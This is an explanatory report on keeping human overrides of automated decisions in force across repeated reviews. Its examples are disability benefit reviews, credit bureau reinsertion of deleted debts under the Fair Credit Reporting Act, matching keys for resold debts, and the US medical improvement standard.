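# Making human overrides persist across repeated automated decisions about the same person

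## What it means for an override to persist

Many automated systems make decisions about the same person more than once. A benefits agency reviews a claimant every year, a health insurer checks each week whether a patient still needs nursing care, a credit bureau loads new data from lenders, and a social media platform scans a post again when somebody reposts it. A human may reverse any of these decisions. Whether the reversal also affects the next decision depends on what the institution kept from it and whether the system uses that information when it decides again.

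An *override* is a human decision that reverses an automated or semi-automated one, whether it comes from a reviewer, an appeal body or a court. A *cycle* is one round of deciding about the same person, such as a yearly review, a weekly coverage check or a new upload of data. An override *persists* if it stays in effect through later cycles for as long as the facts that justified it hold. It need not be permanent, so an agency can end a claimant's benefit when she recovers, despite an earlier override in her favour.

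In an invented case, a woman with a spinal injury receives a disability benefit, and the agency's system reviews her once a year. It reads wage records, medical codes and a questionnaire, computes whether she still qualifies, and stops the payment if the result is negative. No caseworker looks at the file unless the woman objects. One year the system stops her benefit. She objects, and a reviewer goes through the file and restores the payment. A year later the system reviews her again.

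### What the next review can inherit

The later review could take over four things from the dispute. One is the outcome, that her payment is on. The agency has to store this to pay her. But if it stores nothing else and the review recalculates her eligibility from the same inputs, a payment status of "active" doesn't affect the result, and she receives the same letter as last year.

An override is more likely to persist if the reviewer corrects the fact behind the decision as well as the outcome. Suppose the system stopped a woman's benefit because a wage record showed earnings above the limit, and the reviewer found that the wages belonged to another woman with a similar name. If the reviewer only clicks "reinstate", the wages stay in her file and the system will stop her benefit again at the next review. Removing the record from the data used for that review prevents this without anybody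 having to remember the dispute.

The evidence the reviewer relied on, such as a surgeon's letter or a statement from a former employer, can also persist. Keeping it lets a later decision-maker weigh it again, if they can read it. A system that accepts only coded fields cannot use a scanned letter, even if the agency has kept it.

The reason is the reviewer's account of why the first decision was wrong. The payment resumes whether or not anyone records it, so an agency can easily do without it in the short run. But without it, nobody can work out when the override should end. A later reviewer who finds an "active" flag and no explanation cannot tell whether a new medical report undermines the override or is irrelevant to it.

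### Why some overrides should outlast others

Reviewers reverse automated decisions for at least four reasons: the data were wrong, the model or rule was wrong, the system lacked some evidence, or the reviewer judged the same facts differently. How long an override should last varies considerably with the reason.

Where the data were wrong, the correction has no natural end because it concerns a fact about the past: the wages in the 2025 record were not hers. But the override does not apply to new earnings. If a new record in 2028 shows earnings above the limit, the agency may fairly ask whether she has gone back to work. The danger is that the same source sends the *same* false record again, a problem that credit-reporting law has its own rules for.

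An override works differently when the model or rule is wrong. Suppose the system treated any year without a hospital visit as a sign of recovery, and the reviewer held that a person with a stable spinal injury has no reason to visit a hospital. The claimant's file contains no error to correct. The override should hold until the agency fixes the rule, after which the ordinary review will reach the right answer without it. If lawmakers instead adopt the strict rule on purpose, the override ends because the rule is no longer a mistake. How long it lasts depends only on the rule, not on anything that happens to her. The override also helps too few people, since every other claimant with a stable condition faces the same rule and an override in her file does nothing for them.

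Evidence that the system did not have should count for as long as it remains valid. A letter documenting an amputation will still be valid in ten years, while a letter stating that a claimant cannot work for twelve months after an operation expires on a date the reviewer can record at once. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an automated welfare eligibility system that encounters undocumented hardship or income records that conflict with the declared income. It recommends that the system alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand over the case. That is sensible for one review, but at the next one the same records will still conflict and trigger the same alert, and the claimant will have to explain herself again unless the agency kept her explanation where the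 review can use it.

It is hardest to decide how long an override should last when the system and the reviewer judge the same facts differently. Suppose both have it on file that the claimant can sit at a desk for two hours on a good day. The system scores this as capacity for part-time work, while the reviewer thinks no employer could plan around it. Neither has made an identifiable mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how officials who apply policy to individuals have to follow rules, so that everyone is treated equally, and also use discretion to respond to the particular case, although each aim interferes with the other. The argument for a long-lasting override is that discretion means little if the next review discards its result. The argument against is that another reviewer might have agreed with the system, in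 which case the override turns one reviewer's leniency into a lasting feature of one claimant's file, while her neighbour with the same injury gets nothing. A reasonable middle course would keep the override until the facts change or a reviewer with at least equal authority reconsiders the judgment. Running the same model again would not count as reconsideration.

A single override can rest on more than one of these reasons. The reviewer may both strike out the stranger's wages and accept the surgeon's twelve-month letter. The wage correction should then stay in effect after the letter expires, so one expiry date for the whole override would be wrong for at least one of its parts.

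### Lost overrides and stuck overrides

A *lost override* occurs when a later cycle repeats the reversed decision although no relevant fact has changed. For example, the woman's benefit stops again because of the same stranger's wages. A *stuck override* occurs when a later cycle keeps following an override although the relevant facts have changed or the override was wrong. This would happen if the woman had recovered and was working full time, but a flag from four years ago kept her benefit going.

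An agency could abolish either error if it did not mind the other. If every review starts from nothing, no override ever sticks, and every error that nobody corrected at its source comes back. If every override binds for ever, none gets lost, and the agency goes on paying people who recovered long ago. Anything in between accepts some of both, and the recorded reason is what allows an agency to strike the balance case by case. (Benefit law has one device for this, a *change condition*, under which the agency may stop the payment again only if it shows a relevant change.)

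The two errors usually hurt different parties. When an override in a claimant's favour is lost, she goes without income while she objects a second time. The cost of one that lasts too long falls mostly on whoever funds the benefit. But a reviewer may also take away a benefit that the system had granted, and if that override remains in place after the claimant's condition worsens, the error harms her.

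Adding a human to the later cycle does not by itself prevent an override from being lost. The EDPS warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it, and cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Benefit files are very different from mammograms, but the same thing could easily happen with them. If next year's caseworker sees a new recommendation to stop the payment but not the earlier override, she has no reason on her screen to reject the recommendation.

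Research on human oversight also gives a reason not to make overrides too persistent. Green concludes from the empirical literature that people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions that policies assign to them, so some overrides will be mistakes. How much this should worry an agency depends on the kind of failure. Green notes that where policy documents cite evidence on the limits of oversight, the main concern they raise is that people rely too heavily on algorithmic advice. Over-reliance should lead people to miss needed overrides more often than to make mistaken ones.

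### How small losses add up

Even a modest chance of losing an override at each review becomes a large one over several reviews. If each review has the same chance *p* of losing an override, independent of earlier reviews, the share of overrides that survive *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With yearly reviews and a 10% chance of loss at each, about 53% of overrides survive six reviews (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), and fewer than half survive seven. For 90% to survive six reviews, an agency would have to hold the loss to about 1.7% per review.

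Whether an override persists depends as much on the number of decision cycles as on the chance of loss in each one. A weekly check with a 1% chance of losing an override each time loses about 41% of overrides within a year (1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41), while a yearly review with a 10% chance loses only 10%.

These assumptions are rough, and an average risk can hide large differences between overrides. Suppose half of all overrides face no risk, perhaps because they rest on data that the agency corrected at the source, and the other half face a 20% chance of loss at every review. The average risk at the first review is still 10%, and 63% of all overrides survive six reviews instead of 53%, but only 26% of the exposed half survive. A steady yearly rate also doesn't account for a *model update*, the retraining or replacement of the model that makes or recommends the decisions, which could erase many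 overrides in one cycle.

An override can also be lost gradually through *override decay*, in which its influence falls over successive cycles while the relevant facts stay the same. For example, it may weigh heavily in the first review afterwards and less in the second, and by the fifth a routine score outweighs it. Outsiders can most easily observe the *recurrence rate*, the share of overridden decisions that the system or agency makes again within a stated number of cycles or days. This rate includes both justified repeats and lost overrides, so an agency needs further data to separate them.

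### What general rights to human review cover

Several legal systems give people a general right to human involvement in automated decisions, but these rights mostly apply to one decision at a time, so they do not necessarily protect an override in later decisions. Green, who surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, uses "human oversight" to mean "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision". His example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. The EDPS also focuses on real-time oversight, when an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect, although it accepts that audits after the decision can help.

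The best-known of these rights is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least offer human intervention, hear the person's point of view and let her contest "the decision". If the system stops her benefit again next year, that is another decision, which she may contest separately. A public disability benefit would probably fall under the exception for decisions authorised by law, where that law must provide the safeguards, so even her first human review may depend on national rules. The GDPR separately lets people have inaccurate data corrected,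 which helps if a stranger's wages were recorded as hers, but much less if the problem is a bad rule or a disputed judgment.

Article 22 may soon change, though not in a way that would help her at the next review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, which would have rewritten the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The member states resisted, and the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi found that an early compromise text appeared to drop this restructuring. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, again words the article as a right and keeps the power to contest "the decision", but contains nothing on later decisions. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating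 stance* (2026) that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects in February. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can oversee them in use and disregard or reverse an output. This duty does not settle how the system should treat the same person a year later, and it will not apply for some time. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), EDRi complains that the law weakened the Act before key safeguards fully applied. Member states had entered the negotiations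 seeking a deadline of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as reported in CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*.

California comes closest to having a rule about the next decision. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). They apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits agency. A business must generally let consumers opt out of such technology for significant decisions, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. According to a summary in the National Law Review, if the business also plans to use the system's output for another significant decision about the same consumer, its explanation to her must include how it will do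 so. This duty to explain does not require the business to carry a reviewer's correction into the later decision.

That summary predates final approval, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records no substantive changes after the last comment period closed in June 2025. It also shows that the agency considered a kind of persistence rule that applied to data rather than decisions. The proposed regulations contained subsections on ensuring that deleted information remains deleted, but the agency removed them before adoption.

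## Recording an override and recognising the same case again

US credit reporting law has long had a rule meant to keep deleted information deleted, like the one California's privacy agency dropped from its draft. It applies to credit bureaus, which keep files on how people have handled their debts. The three largest are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders and debt collectors regularly upload account data to these files, and the bureaus sell reports based on them to lenders, landlords and employers. Each upload is a cycle, because the bureau decides again whether an account belongs on a person's file. A debt the bureau removed in March can arrive again in April, and it stays off the file only if the bureau's system recognises it.

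Much of the evidence on how this works comes from the *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces credit reporting law. When a consumer disputes an entry, Equifax usually sends a coded form to the company that supplied the entry and applies the reply, which is a two-digit code and any updated account data. The CFPB found that this process was "almost entirely automated" and that Equifax accepted the supplier's answer without any review in the vast majority of disputes. Equifax settles a limited number itself, for instance when a consumer sends a document that meets its criteria. A deletion may therefore have been decided by someone at Equifax, by someone at the supplier, or automatically. Only a deletion that a person decided on is an override, but Equifax can lose automatic deletions in the same ways.

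### The rule on reinsertion

Section 611(a)(5) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts when a credit bureau may reinsert information into a person's file after deleting it in a dispute because it was inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The supplier must first certify that the information is complete and accurate. After reinserting it, the bureau must notify the consumer within five business days and tell her in writing which supplier was involved and that she may add a statement disputing the entry. The Act also requires bureaus to maintain reasonable procedures to prevent deleted information from reappearing.

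The law lets deleted information return because a deletion does not always mean the information was false. A bureau normally has 30 days to reinvestigate a dispute and must delete anything it cannot verify. A lender that missed the deadline may find the signed contract a month later. If the deletion were final, it would be a stuck override that kept a genuine debt off the file.

Certification is a weak safeguard, though, because the supplier does not have to show that anything has changed. A lender whose ledger is wrong can certify the wrong balance in good faith. The consumer then depends on the notice, which at least lets her object again before a landlord or lender turns her down.

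The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) alleges that between February 2019 and February 2020 Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts instead of investigating them within 30 days, and that it later processed the disputes and restored some of the information. Nobody had yet judged those entries wrong, so restoring them did not necessarily undo an override. But a bureau that records only the deletion cannot distinguish these entries from debts that somebody examined and found to be false.

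### How Equifax lost deletions and corrections

Equifax agreed to the order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. It was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB traced the flaws in its dispute process to at least October 2017. The CFPB's case summary, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, lists a penalty of $15 million.

Equifax's general policy was to "suppress" an item that it deleted after a dispute. The item no longer appeared on reports, but a trace of it remained in the system's metadata, so that the system could compare later uploads with it. In some circumstances, however, Equifax "hard deleted" the item and kept no trace. The consumer cannot see the difference at first, since the debt is gone from her report either way. When the supplier uploads it again, a hard-deleted debt looks like any other new account. Somebody who asks a bureau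 to erase every trace of a false debt may therefore be asking for weaker protection. (Suppression has limits of its own, because the reversed entry may remain in data that somebody later uses to train a model.)

A suppressed record is useful only if the system can connect it to the new one. The system does this with a *match key*, the fields it compares to recognise that a new record or case is one already overridden. Equifax generally allowed a deleted account or bankruptcy record back in unless certain fields matched exactly or differed only trivially. The CFPB concluded that the same information could get past the block if it came from a different supplier, and that this significantly affected consumers whose debts were sold.

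In some instances, Equifax also let suppliers send batch files that wrongly overwrote information it might already have corrected. Suppose a lender reports a payment as 90 days late, and the bureau changes it to "on time" after a dispute. The account remains on the file, so the bureau has no deleted account to suppress. If the lender doesn't correct its own records, its next batch will contain the late payment again. To stop this, the bureau would have to lock the corrected field, or store the rejected value and compare new uploads with it. The certification rule fits this case poorly because it covers information that a bureau has "deleted". A consumer could argue that the bureau deleted the old value when it replaced it, or rely on the bureau's general duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy.

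When a credit file contains two copies of a debt, deleting one does not necessarily remove the other. A coding error at Equifax in March 2022 duplicated disputed collection accounts in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the error in April but took until at least November to finish removing the duplicates. During the cleanup, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

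Better matching would have solved only part of the problem, because even when Equifax recognised that a deleted item had returned, it sometimes failed to get the supplier's certification or to notify the consumer on time.

A consumer who discovered the debt herself then had to dispute it again, and Equifax had no dispute code for information that had come back after a deletion. It coded the complaint as a first dispute, typically without checking whether there had been an earlier one. It also did not tell the supplier that the consumer had already won. If she submitted more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax's policy was to presume the later ones frivolous unless she provided new information. This is particularly hard on someone who sent all her evidence the first time and has nothing new to add.

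An employee would have had trouble looking up the earlier dispute, because Equifax kept the information in several systems and staff had to reconstruct past results from limited data. The consumer's own paperwork might not have helped either, because in some of the letters announcing the result, Equifax said both that it had verified the disputed information as accurate and that it had deleted the item.

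### What the order requires instead

Equifax must now keep a single record of each dispute for three years, although it has to keep recordings of phone calls for only one year. The record must include everything the consumer and the supplier submitted, every change to the file, and the resolution, but the reason for the decision is not expressly required.

The order also requires matching rules that identify "likely identical accounts", whether they come from the same supplier or another. This standard is much looser than a near-exact match. Equifax had to submit the rules to the CFPB, which could tell it to revise them. Equifax must also check at least once a year whether its procedures for preventing reinsertion work.

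For repeat disputes, Equifax must add a marker showing whether an earlier dispute led to a deletion or correction. It must review the earlier disputes before it dismisses a new one as frivolous or decides it against the consumer. It must also consider repeat disputes when it assesses which suppliers investigate badly, so that a recurring error can count against the company that sends it.

These provisions leave a gap for resold debts. The order defines a repeat dispute as one about information the consumer already disputed within the previous 90 days. If Equifax deletes a debt in January and a new collector uploads it in August, the consumer's next complaint is not a repeat dispute, so the special review does not apply. Staff should be able to find the old record, but whether the debt stays off the consumer's file depends mainly on the matching rules. The three-year limit could also matter.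 Most negative entries can stay on a US credit file for seven years, so a debt could return after Equifax has discarded the record of why it was deleted.

### The dispute over resold debts at Experian

The CFPB makes a similar allegation against Experian, which typically processes over a million disputes a month. According to the CFPB, Experian's block works only against the supplier that originally reported the debt. If a lender deletes a disputed account and then sells the debt, the buyer can report it again under its own name. Experian allegedly did not compare the date of first delinquency (when the borrower first fell behind), the recent balance, the highest balance or the name of the original creditor. The CFPB alleges that because Experian did not recognise these debts as reinsertions, it neither asked the new supplier to certify them nor notified the consumer.

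Experian argued that no court had ever required a bureau to detect when a later supplier reports a deleted account. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Michelle Williams Court answered that the Act's reinsertion rule also applies when a different supplier reports the information. She cited a 2015 decision from Florida, under which the key question is whether the bureau has put back information that the consumer previously disputed, whatever its source or form. She also cited a 2004 case from Connecticut in which a second company reported an account that the first had deleted. Matching was easier in that case because the account number stayed the same and the bureau knew that the first company had sold its accounts to the second.

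The ruling allowed the reinsertion claims to proceed, but a court at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true. The judge left open whether Experian had difficulty matching accounts that might make its conduct reasonable. This may become the central factual question, and it concerns the match key. Ignoring the original creditor and the date of first delinquency is hard to justify if they reliably accompany a resold debt, but Experian has a better defence if buyers often omit them or get them wrong.

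The judge also noted that consumers who sue under these parts of the Act must show that a particular entry was inaccurate, but the CFPB need not. So a consumer whose debt was deleted because nobody could verify it may struggle to enforce the reinsertion rule herself. Even if she knows that the bureau skipped the certification, she would still have to show that the entry was wrong.

The CFPB filed a second amended complaint in August 2025, and the court refused to dismiss it in October, according to the agency's litigation summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. Experian filed its answer in November. Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court struck out one of the five defences the CFPB had challenged. That defence was laches, the argument that a plaintiff waited too long to sue. In mid-2026 the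 CFPB still listed the case as in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. No court has yet decided whether the reinsertion allegations are true.

### Matching a resold $1,200 debt

An invented example shows why the choice of fields matters. A man buys a sofa on credit from Lakeside Bank, returns it, and gets a letter from the shop confirming that the loan is cancelled. The bank still reports that he owes $1,200. He disputes the debt, an employee at the credit bureau accepts the letter, and the bureau deletes and suppresses the account. Seven months later, Lakeside sells a bundle of unpaid loans, including this one, to a collector called Orchard Recovery, which adds $60 in charges and uploads the debt.

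| Field | Suppressed record | New record | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Lakeside Bank | Orchard Recovery | No |
| Account number | 48213 | OR-7790 | No |
| Original creditor | Lakeside Bank | Lakeside Bank | Yes |
| Date of first delinquency | March 2024 | March 2024 | Yes |
| Balance | $1,200 | $1,260 | Only with a tolerance of at least 5% |

A key that requires the same supplier or the same account number won't match the debt. Tolerating trivial differences, such as a missing hyphen, doesn't help, because Orchard has given the account an entirely new number. A tester could find this weakness by changing only the supplier and the account number and checking whether the block still applies.

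A key made up of the original creditor, the date of first delinquency and a balance within 5% identifies the same debt after it is sold. To match the creditor, the system must compare two differently labelled fields, because Lakeside's own upload may name the bank only as the supplier, while Orchard's names it as the original creditor. The date is especially useful because it should not change when a debt is sold. The seven-year reporting period depends on when the borrower first fell behind, and a sale does not restart it.

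The looser key can also block a genuine debt. Suppose the man bought a table with a second loan from Lakeside, kept the table, and stopped paying in March 2024 as well. He owes $1,180, and Orchard buys this debt too. The creditor and the date are the same as for the sofa, and $1,180 is within 5% of $1,200, so the system treats the table loan as the deleted debt. Narrowing the tolerance to 1% would let the table loan through, but the sofa debt would also return, because its balance is now 5% higher. No tolerance for the balance can block the sofa debt and admit the table loan, because the table loan's balance is closer to $1,200. The bureau needs Orchard to supply another field that distinguishes the loans, such as the opening date or Lakeside's original account number.

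How loose a key should be depends on what happens after a match. Suppose 10,000 new collection accounts arrive for people who have had a debt deleted, and 300 of them are those deleted debts. A loose key recognises 280 of the 300, but also flags 1% of the other 9,700, which is 97 accounts. About a quarter of the flagged accounts are then genuine debts. If the bureau rejects every flagged account automatically, it hides 97 genuine debts from lenders. If it only holds them until the collector certifies them, the cost is some delay and paperwork. (Social media platforms face a similar choice when they compare new images with banks of known ones.)

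The reinsertion rule takes the second approach, so bureaus have good reason to use fairly loose keys. Its weakness is that Orchard may certify the sofa debt as well. Orchard bought the loan from Lakeside, whose records still show the debt as unpaid, and may never have seen the shop's letter. A bureau employee could catch this by comparing the certification with the letter. So a match should direct the employee to the evidence from the first dispute as well as trigger a request for certification.

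### A number the person carries

US aviation security uses a match key that travellers supply themselves. Before passengers fly, the Secure Flight programme automatically compares their names, dates of birth and sex with watchlist records, and analysts review possible matches. An innocent traveller who resembles somebody on a list may be stopped on one trip, cleared by an officer, and stopped again on the next. She can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which reviews her case and gives her a redress control number. If she enters the number in later bookings, the system can use it to tell her apart from the person on the list.

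This avoids much of the guesswork in the sofa example. The number is unique to her and stays the same when she changes airline or address, so the system does not have to infer who she is from details she may share with others. But she has to provide it every time, and if she or a travel agent leaves it out, her booking again looks like that of anyone else with a similar name. The number also doesn't guarantee that she will never be stopped, and it shouldn't, because officials may have a new reason to stop her.

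To find out how well the system works, the government would need to measure how many cleared travellers its staff stop again because of the same confusion, and compare bookings that include a redress number with bookings that do not. Counting the people who hold a redress number would not show this.

The same idea would be harder to apply to credit reporting. A traveller takes part in each booking, but a consumer is not involved when a collector uploads a debt. A dispute number she held would help only after she noticed that the debt had returned. To prevent the reinsertion, the number would have to be attached to the debt, so that Lakeside passed it to Orchard and Orchard included it in the upload. This would work only if sellers were required to disclose that a debt had been deleted after a dispute, because disclosure makes the debt harder to sell.

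### How often deleted debts return

Neither the Equifax order nor the amended Experian complaint gives a reinsertion rate. The CFPB found that Equifax's dispute failures harmed millions of consumers, but that figure covers all the failures together, including disputes that Equifax never properly investigated. The Federal Trade Commission's 2015 follow-up to its study of credit report accuracy cannot supply the rate, because it predates the period the Equifax findings cover.

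The closest recent figures concern whether bureaus can find earlier disputes. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares what consumers and bureaus reported about complaints involving inaccurate information or a bureau's investigation. About 90% of the consumers said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's rate was much higher and in most months exceeded the share of consumers who reported an earlier dispute.

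The low figures are consistent with the missing records at Equifax, but they don't prove that the bureaus lost the disputes. Some consumers may have been mistaken, and the CFPB notes that credit repair companies and AI tools have contributed to a very large rise in complaints. Experian's records are also unlikely to be so much better than those of the other two bureaus. The three may be answering the question in different ways. For instance, one may count any earlier dispute, while another counts only a dispute about the same item.

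The same report contains a more specific sign that bureaus do not keep the reasons for their decisions. Bureaus can tell the CFPB whether their first investigation found an error by the supplier, but only Equifax reported any. It seems implausible that the other two never found one, given how many disputes they handle.

A bureau could in principle calculate the rate from its own files by counting how many of the debts it deleted in one year reappeared within the next two. But if it identified them with the same match key that failed to block them, every resold debt that slipped through would look like a new account, and the measured rate would be close to zero. To get a credible estimate, the bureau would need to use a looser key to find possible cases and have staff check a sample by hand.

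The yearly review that the CFPB requires of Equifax could produce such an estimate, but the order does not require Equifax to publish it. Outsiders are also losing one of the few alternative sources. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB announced in 2026 that it would stop publishing consumers' narratives of their complaints. Researchers could have searched these narratives for people whose deleted debts had come back under a new collector's name.

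## Requiring a change before a benefit is reviewed again

Unlike a credit bureau, a disability agency seldom has trouble recognising a case, because it knows who the claimant is and usually has her file. But it can still review the same file again and decide differently. In the United States, the agency generally cannot stop a disability benefit without showing that the claimant's health has improved since the last decision in her favour. In the United Kingdom, a new medical report is enough to reopen an award of Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people with the extra costs of a long-term disability. The earlier award is then one factor among others in the new decision.

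People make the medical decisions in both countries, while computers help determine whom they review and when. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Medical Continuing Disability Reviews* for fiscal year 2020 explains that the US agency uses scoring models to estimate how likely each adult is to have improved. The agency mails a questionnaire to people with a low likelihood and sends the others to a full medical review, in which an examiner studies the evidence. In fiscal year 2025, it completed about 1.36 million periodic reviews, of which 401,000 were full medical reviews. An appeal that restores a benefit reverses an examiner's judgment in a case that software selected, so it overrides at most a semi-automated decision.

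The US models suit a change condition well because they estimate whether a person has changed, whereas the invented system recalculates the eligibility of the woman with the spinal injury every year. A wrong estimate may cause an unnecessary review, but it does not stop the person's payment.

### Why Congress required a change

*Social Security Disability Programs* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the rule came about. Congress ordered regular reviews after some studies indicated that many people on disability benefits could work. State examiners applied the same criteria as for new claims, so every review was in effect a new application. In 1981 and 1982, about 45% of the people they reviewed lost their benefits, and the Social Security Administration did not have to show that any of them had recovered.

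Disability groups and others objected that examiners were removing people who still qualified. By 1984 the agency had halted all reviews, and Congress passed a law that year requiring substantial evidence of medical improvement before the agency could stop a benefit. The agency resumed reviews under the new standard in January 1986.

Terminations are now much rarer. In fiscal year 2020, examiners ended benefits in about 13% of full medical reviews of disabled workers, according to the Social Security Administration. The standard may not explain the whole drop, because the reviews of the early 1980s probably reached many people who had recovered years before. But since 1993 the agency has screened out many of those least likely to have improved, which should raise the termination rate among the rest.

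### The medical improvement standard as an algorithm

An examiner first has to find the *comparison point decision*, the most recent final decision that considered the medical evidence and found the claimant disabled. The Social Security Administration's staff instruction *Comparison Point Decision (CPD)* (2024) allows a judge's decision on appeal to serve as the comparison point. If a claimant wins her appeal on medical grounds, the next examiner therefore has to start from the judge's decision. Some favourable decisions do not count because they contain no medical findings to compare against. These include decisions based solely on work and decisions that reinstated people because the agency had suspended reviews.

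A federal regulation, the Social Security Administration's *How we will determine whether your disability continues or ends*, then sets out eight steps:

1. Is she doing substantial paid work? If so, benefits end once any trial work period is over.
2. If not, do her current impairments match the severity of a condition on the agency's list of disabling impairments? If so, benefits continue.
3. If not, have the impairments she had at the comparison point become less severe? If so, go to step 4. Otherwise go to step 5.
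4. Has this improvement increased her capacity for basic work activities? If so, go to step 6. Otherwise go to step 5.
5. Does an exception apply? If none does, benefits continue. Some exceptions lead to step 6, and others end benefits immediately.
6. Do all her current impairments together significantly limit basic work activities? If not, benefits end.
7. If they do, can she still do work she has done in the past? If so, benefits end.
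8. If not, can she do other work, given her remaining abilities, age, education and experience? If so, benefits end. Otherwise they continue.

Steps 3 to 5 contain the change condition, and the later steps test whether the recipient can work now, so improvement alone is not enough to end a benefit. Step 3 compares only the old impairments, but steps 6 to 8 include new ones. A woman whose back heals may keep her benefit if she has since developed heart disease.

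The regulation counts "any decrease" in severity as improvement if symptoms, signs or laboratory findings show it. But the Social Security Administration's *Step-by-Step Discussion of the Title II and Adult Title XVI Continuing Disability* (2024), which instructs examiners, excludes minor changes. Each favourable medical decision becomes the new comparison point, so a claimant who recovers slightly between reviews could pass all of them and end up far healthier than when she first qualified.

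### What the next examiner may not reconsider

The standard protects earlier judgments as well as earlier facts. The regulation gives the example of a man with unstable diabetes. The first examiner thought his condition was as severe as one on the agency's list and granted the benefit. At the review, his symptoms and test results are the same, but the new examiner thinks his condition is clearly less severe than the listed one. The benefit continues, because ending it would only substitute her judgment for the first examiner's.

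She also may not reassess what the claimant was capable of at the comparison point. If the earlier decision rested on the list of impairments, she must use the version that applied at the time, even if the agency has since revised or abolished it. People who qualified under the old list therefore don't lose benefits just because the new one is stricter. This protects claimants more than treating an override as expired once the rule behind it changes.

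But the staff instructions require the examiner to read the old evidence, including the earlier symptoms, signs and laboratory findings, because a summary of the assessment is not enough for a proper comparison.

The regulation also requires examiners to decide on a neutral basis, without inferring anything about the claimant's present condition from the earlier decision in her favor. Examiners have found it hard to do this while respecting the earlier judgment. GAO found that in a majority of the state agencies that conducted the reviews, examiners wrongly presumed that the disability continued.

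If the earlier file is missing, the agency bears most of the risk. The examiner first checks whether the claimant can work now. If she can, the agency considers reconstructing the old evidence, but if it doesn't try or fails, it cannot find medical improvement. Such a rule gives an agency a strong reason to keep its records. Equifax had much less reason to keep its own, since the consumer suffered when the company could not find her earlier dispute.

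### The spinal injury under the US rule

Suppose the woman with the spinal injury wins her appeal because she can sit at a desk for only two hours, and only on a good day. A year later she has not been to a hospital, and her doctor reports the same pain and limited movement. She is not working, and her injury doesn't match any condition on the list. At step 3 the examiner finds no improvement. The lack of hospital visits doesn't count as improvement, because it is not a symptom, a sign or a laboratory finding. The examiner may think that two hours is enough for a part-time job, but must not reopen that question. If no exception applies, the payment continues at step 5.

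If an operation has enabled the woman to sit for six hours, steps 3 and 4 are satisfied and the examiner goes on to ask whether she can work. The earlier override does not prevent this.

The medical change standard protects her much less well against the stranger's wages, so the wrong data still has to be removed. Step 1 comes before any medical comparison. If the false wage record returns and appears to show substantial work, the agency could end her benefit without considering her spine. An earlier ruling that the wages were not hers would not count as a comparison point either, because it concerned only work.

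### Benefits that the agency should never have granted

Strong protection can also preserve mistakes. If an examiner wrongly grants a benefit and the claimant's condition stays the same, later examiners will find no improvement, and she could receive the money until she retires. GAO did its study partly because some observers thought the standard kept people on benefits who could work. It found that only 2.8% of the people reviewed between 1999 and 2005 left the programmes because they had improved. This figure doesn't show that many of the others should have left, and GAO could not determine how often the problems it found had affected a decision.

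The exceptions are meant to deal with such mistakes. The most important one lets the agency stop a benefit if substantial evidence shows that the earlier decision was wrong, and the regulation limits this to three situations:

- **The decision was wrong on its face.** An examiner granted a benefit for epilepsy under a rule that required more than one major seizure a month, but the file showed only one or two a year.
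- **Required evidence was missing.** The agency relied on a lung test without the tracings that should have accompanied it, and the tracings later show that the test was invalid.
- **New evidence refutes the old.** Doctors discover that a tumour they had thought malignant was benign all along.

Even then, the agency must show that the claimant can work now. It can apply the exception retroactively only if it meets the separate conditions for reopening an old decision, so finding an error doesn't automatically mean she was never entitled to past payments.

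Other exceptions apply when the claimant's health has not changed but something else has. For example, a man who can do only sedentary work may have retrained as a computer programmer. A better diagnostic test can also justify ending a benefit, but only if it shows that the impairment is less disabling than the agency had thought. The test must also have become generally available after the comparison point, because otherwise an examiner could order a different existing test at every review until one gave the result she wanted.

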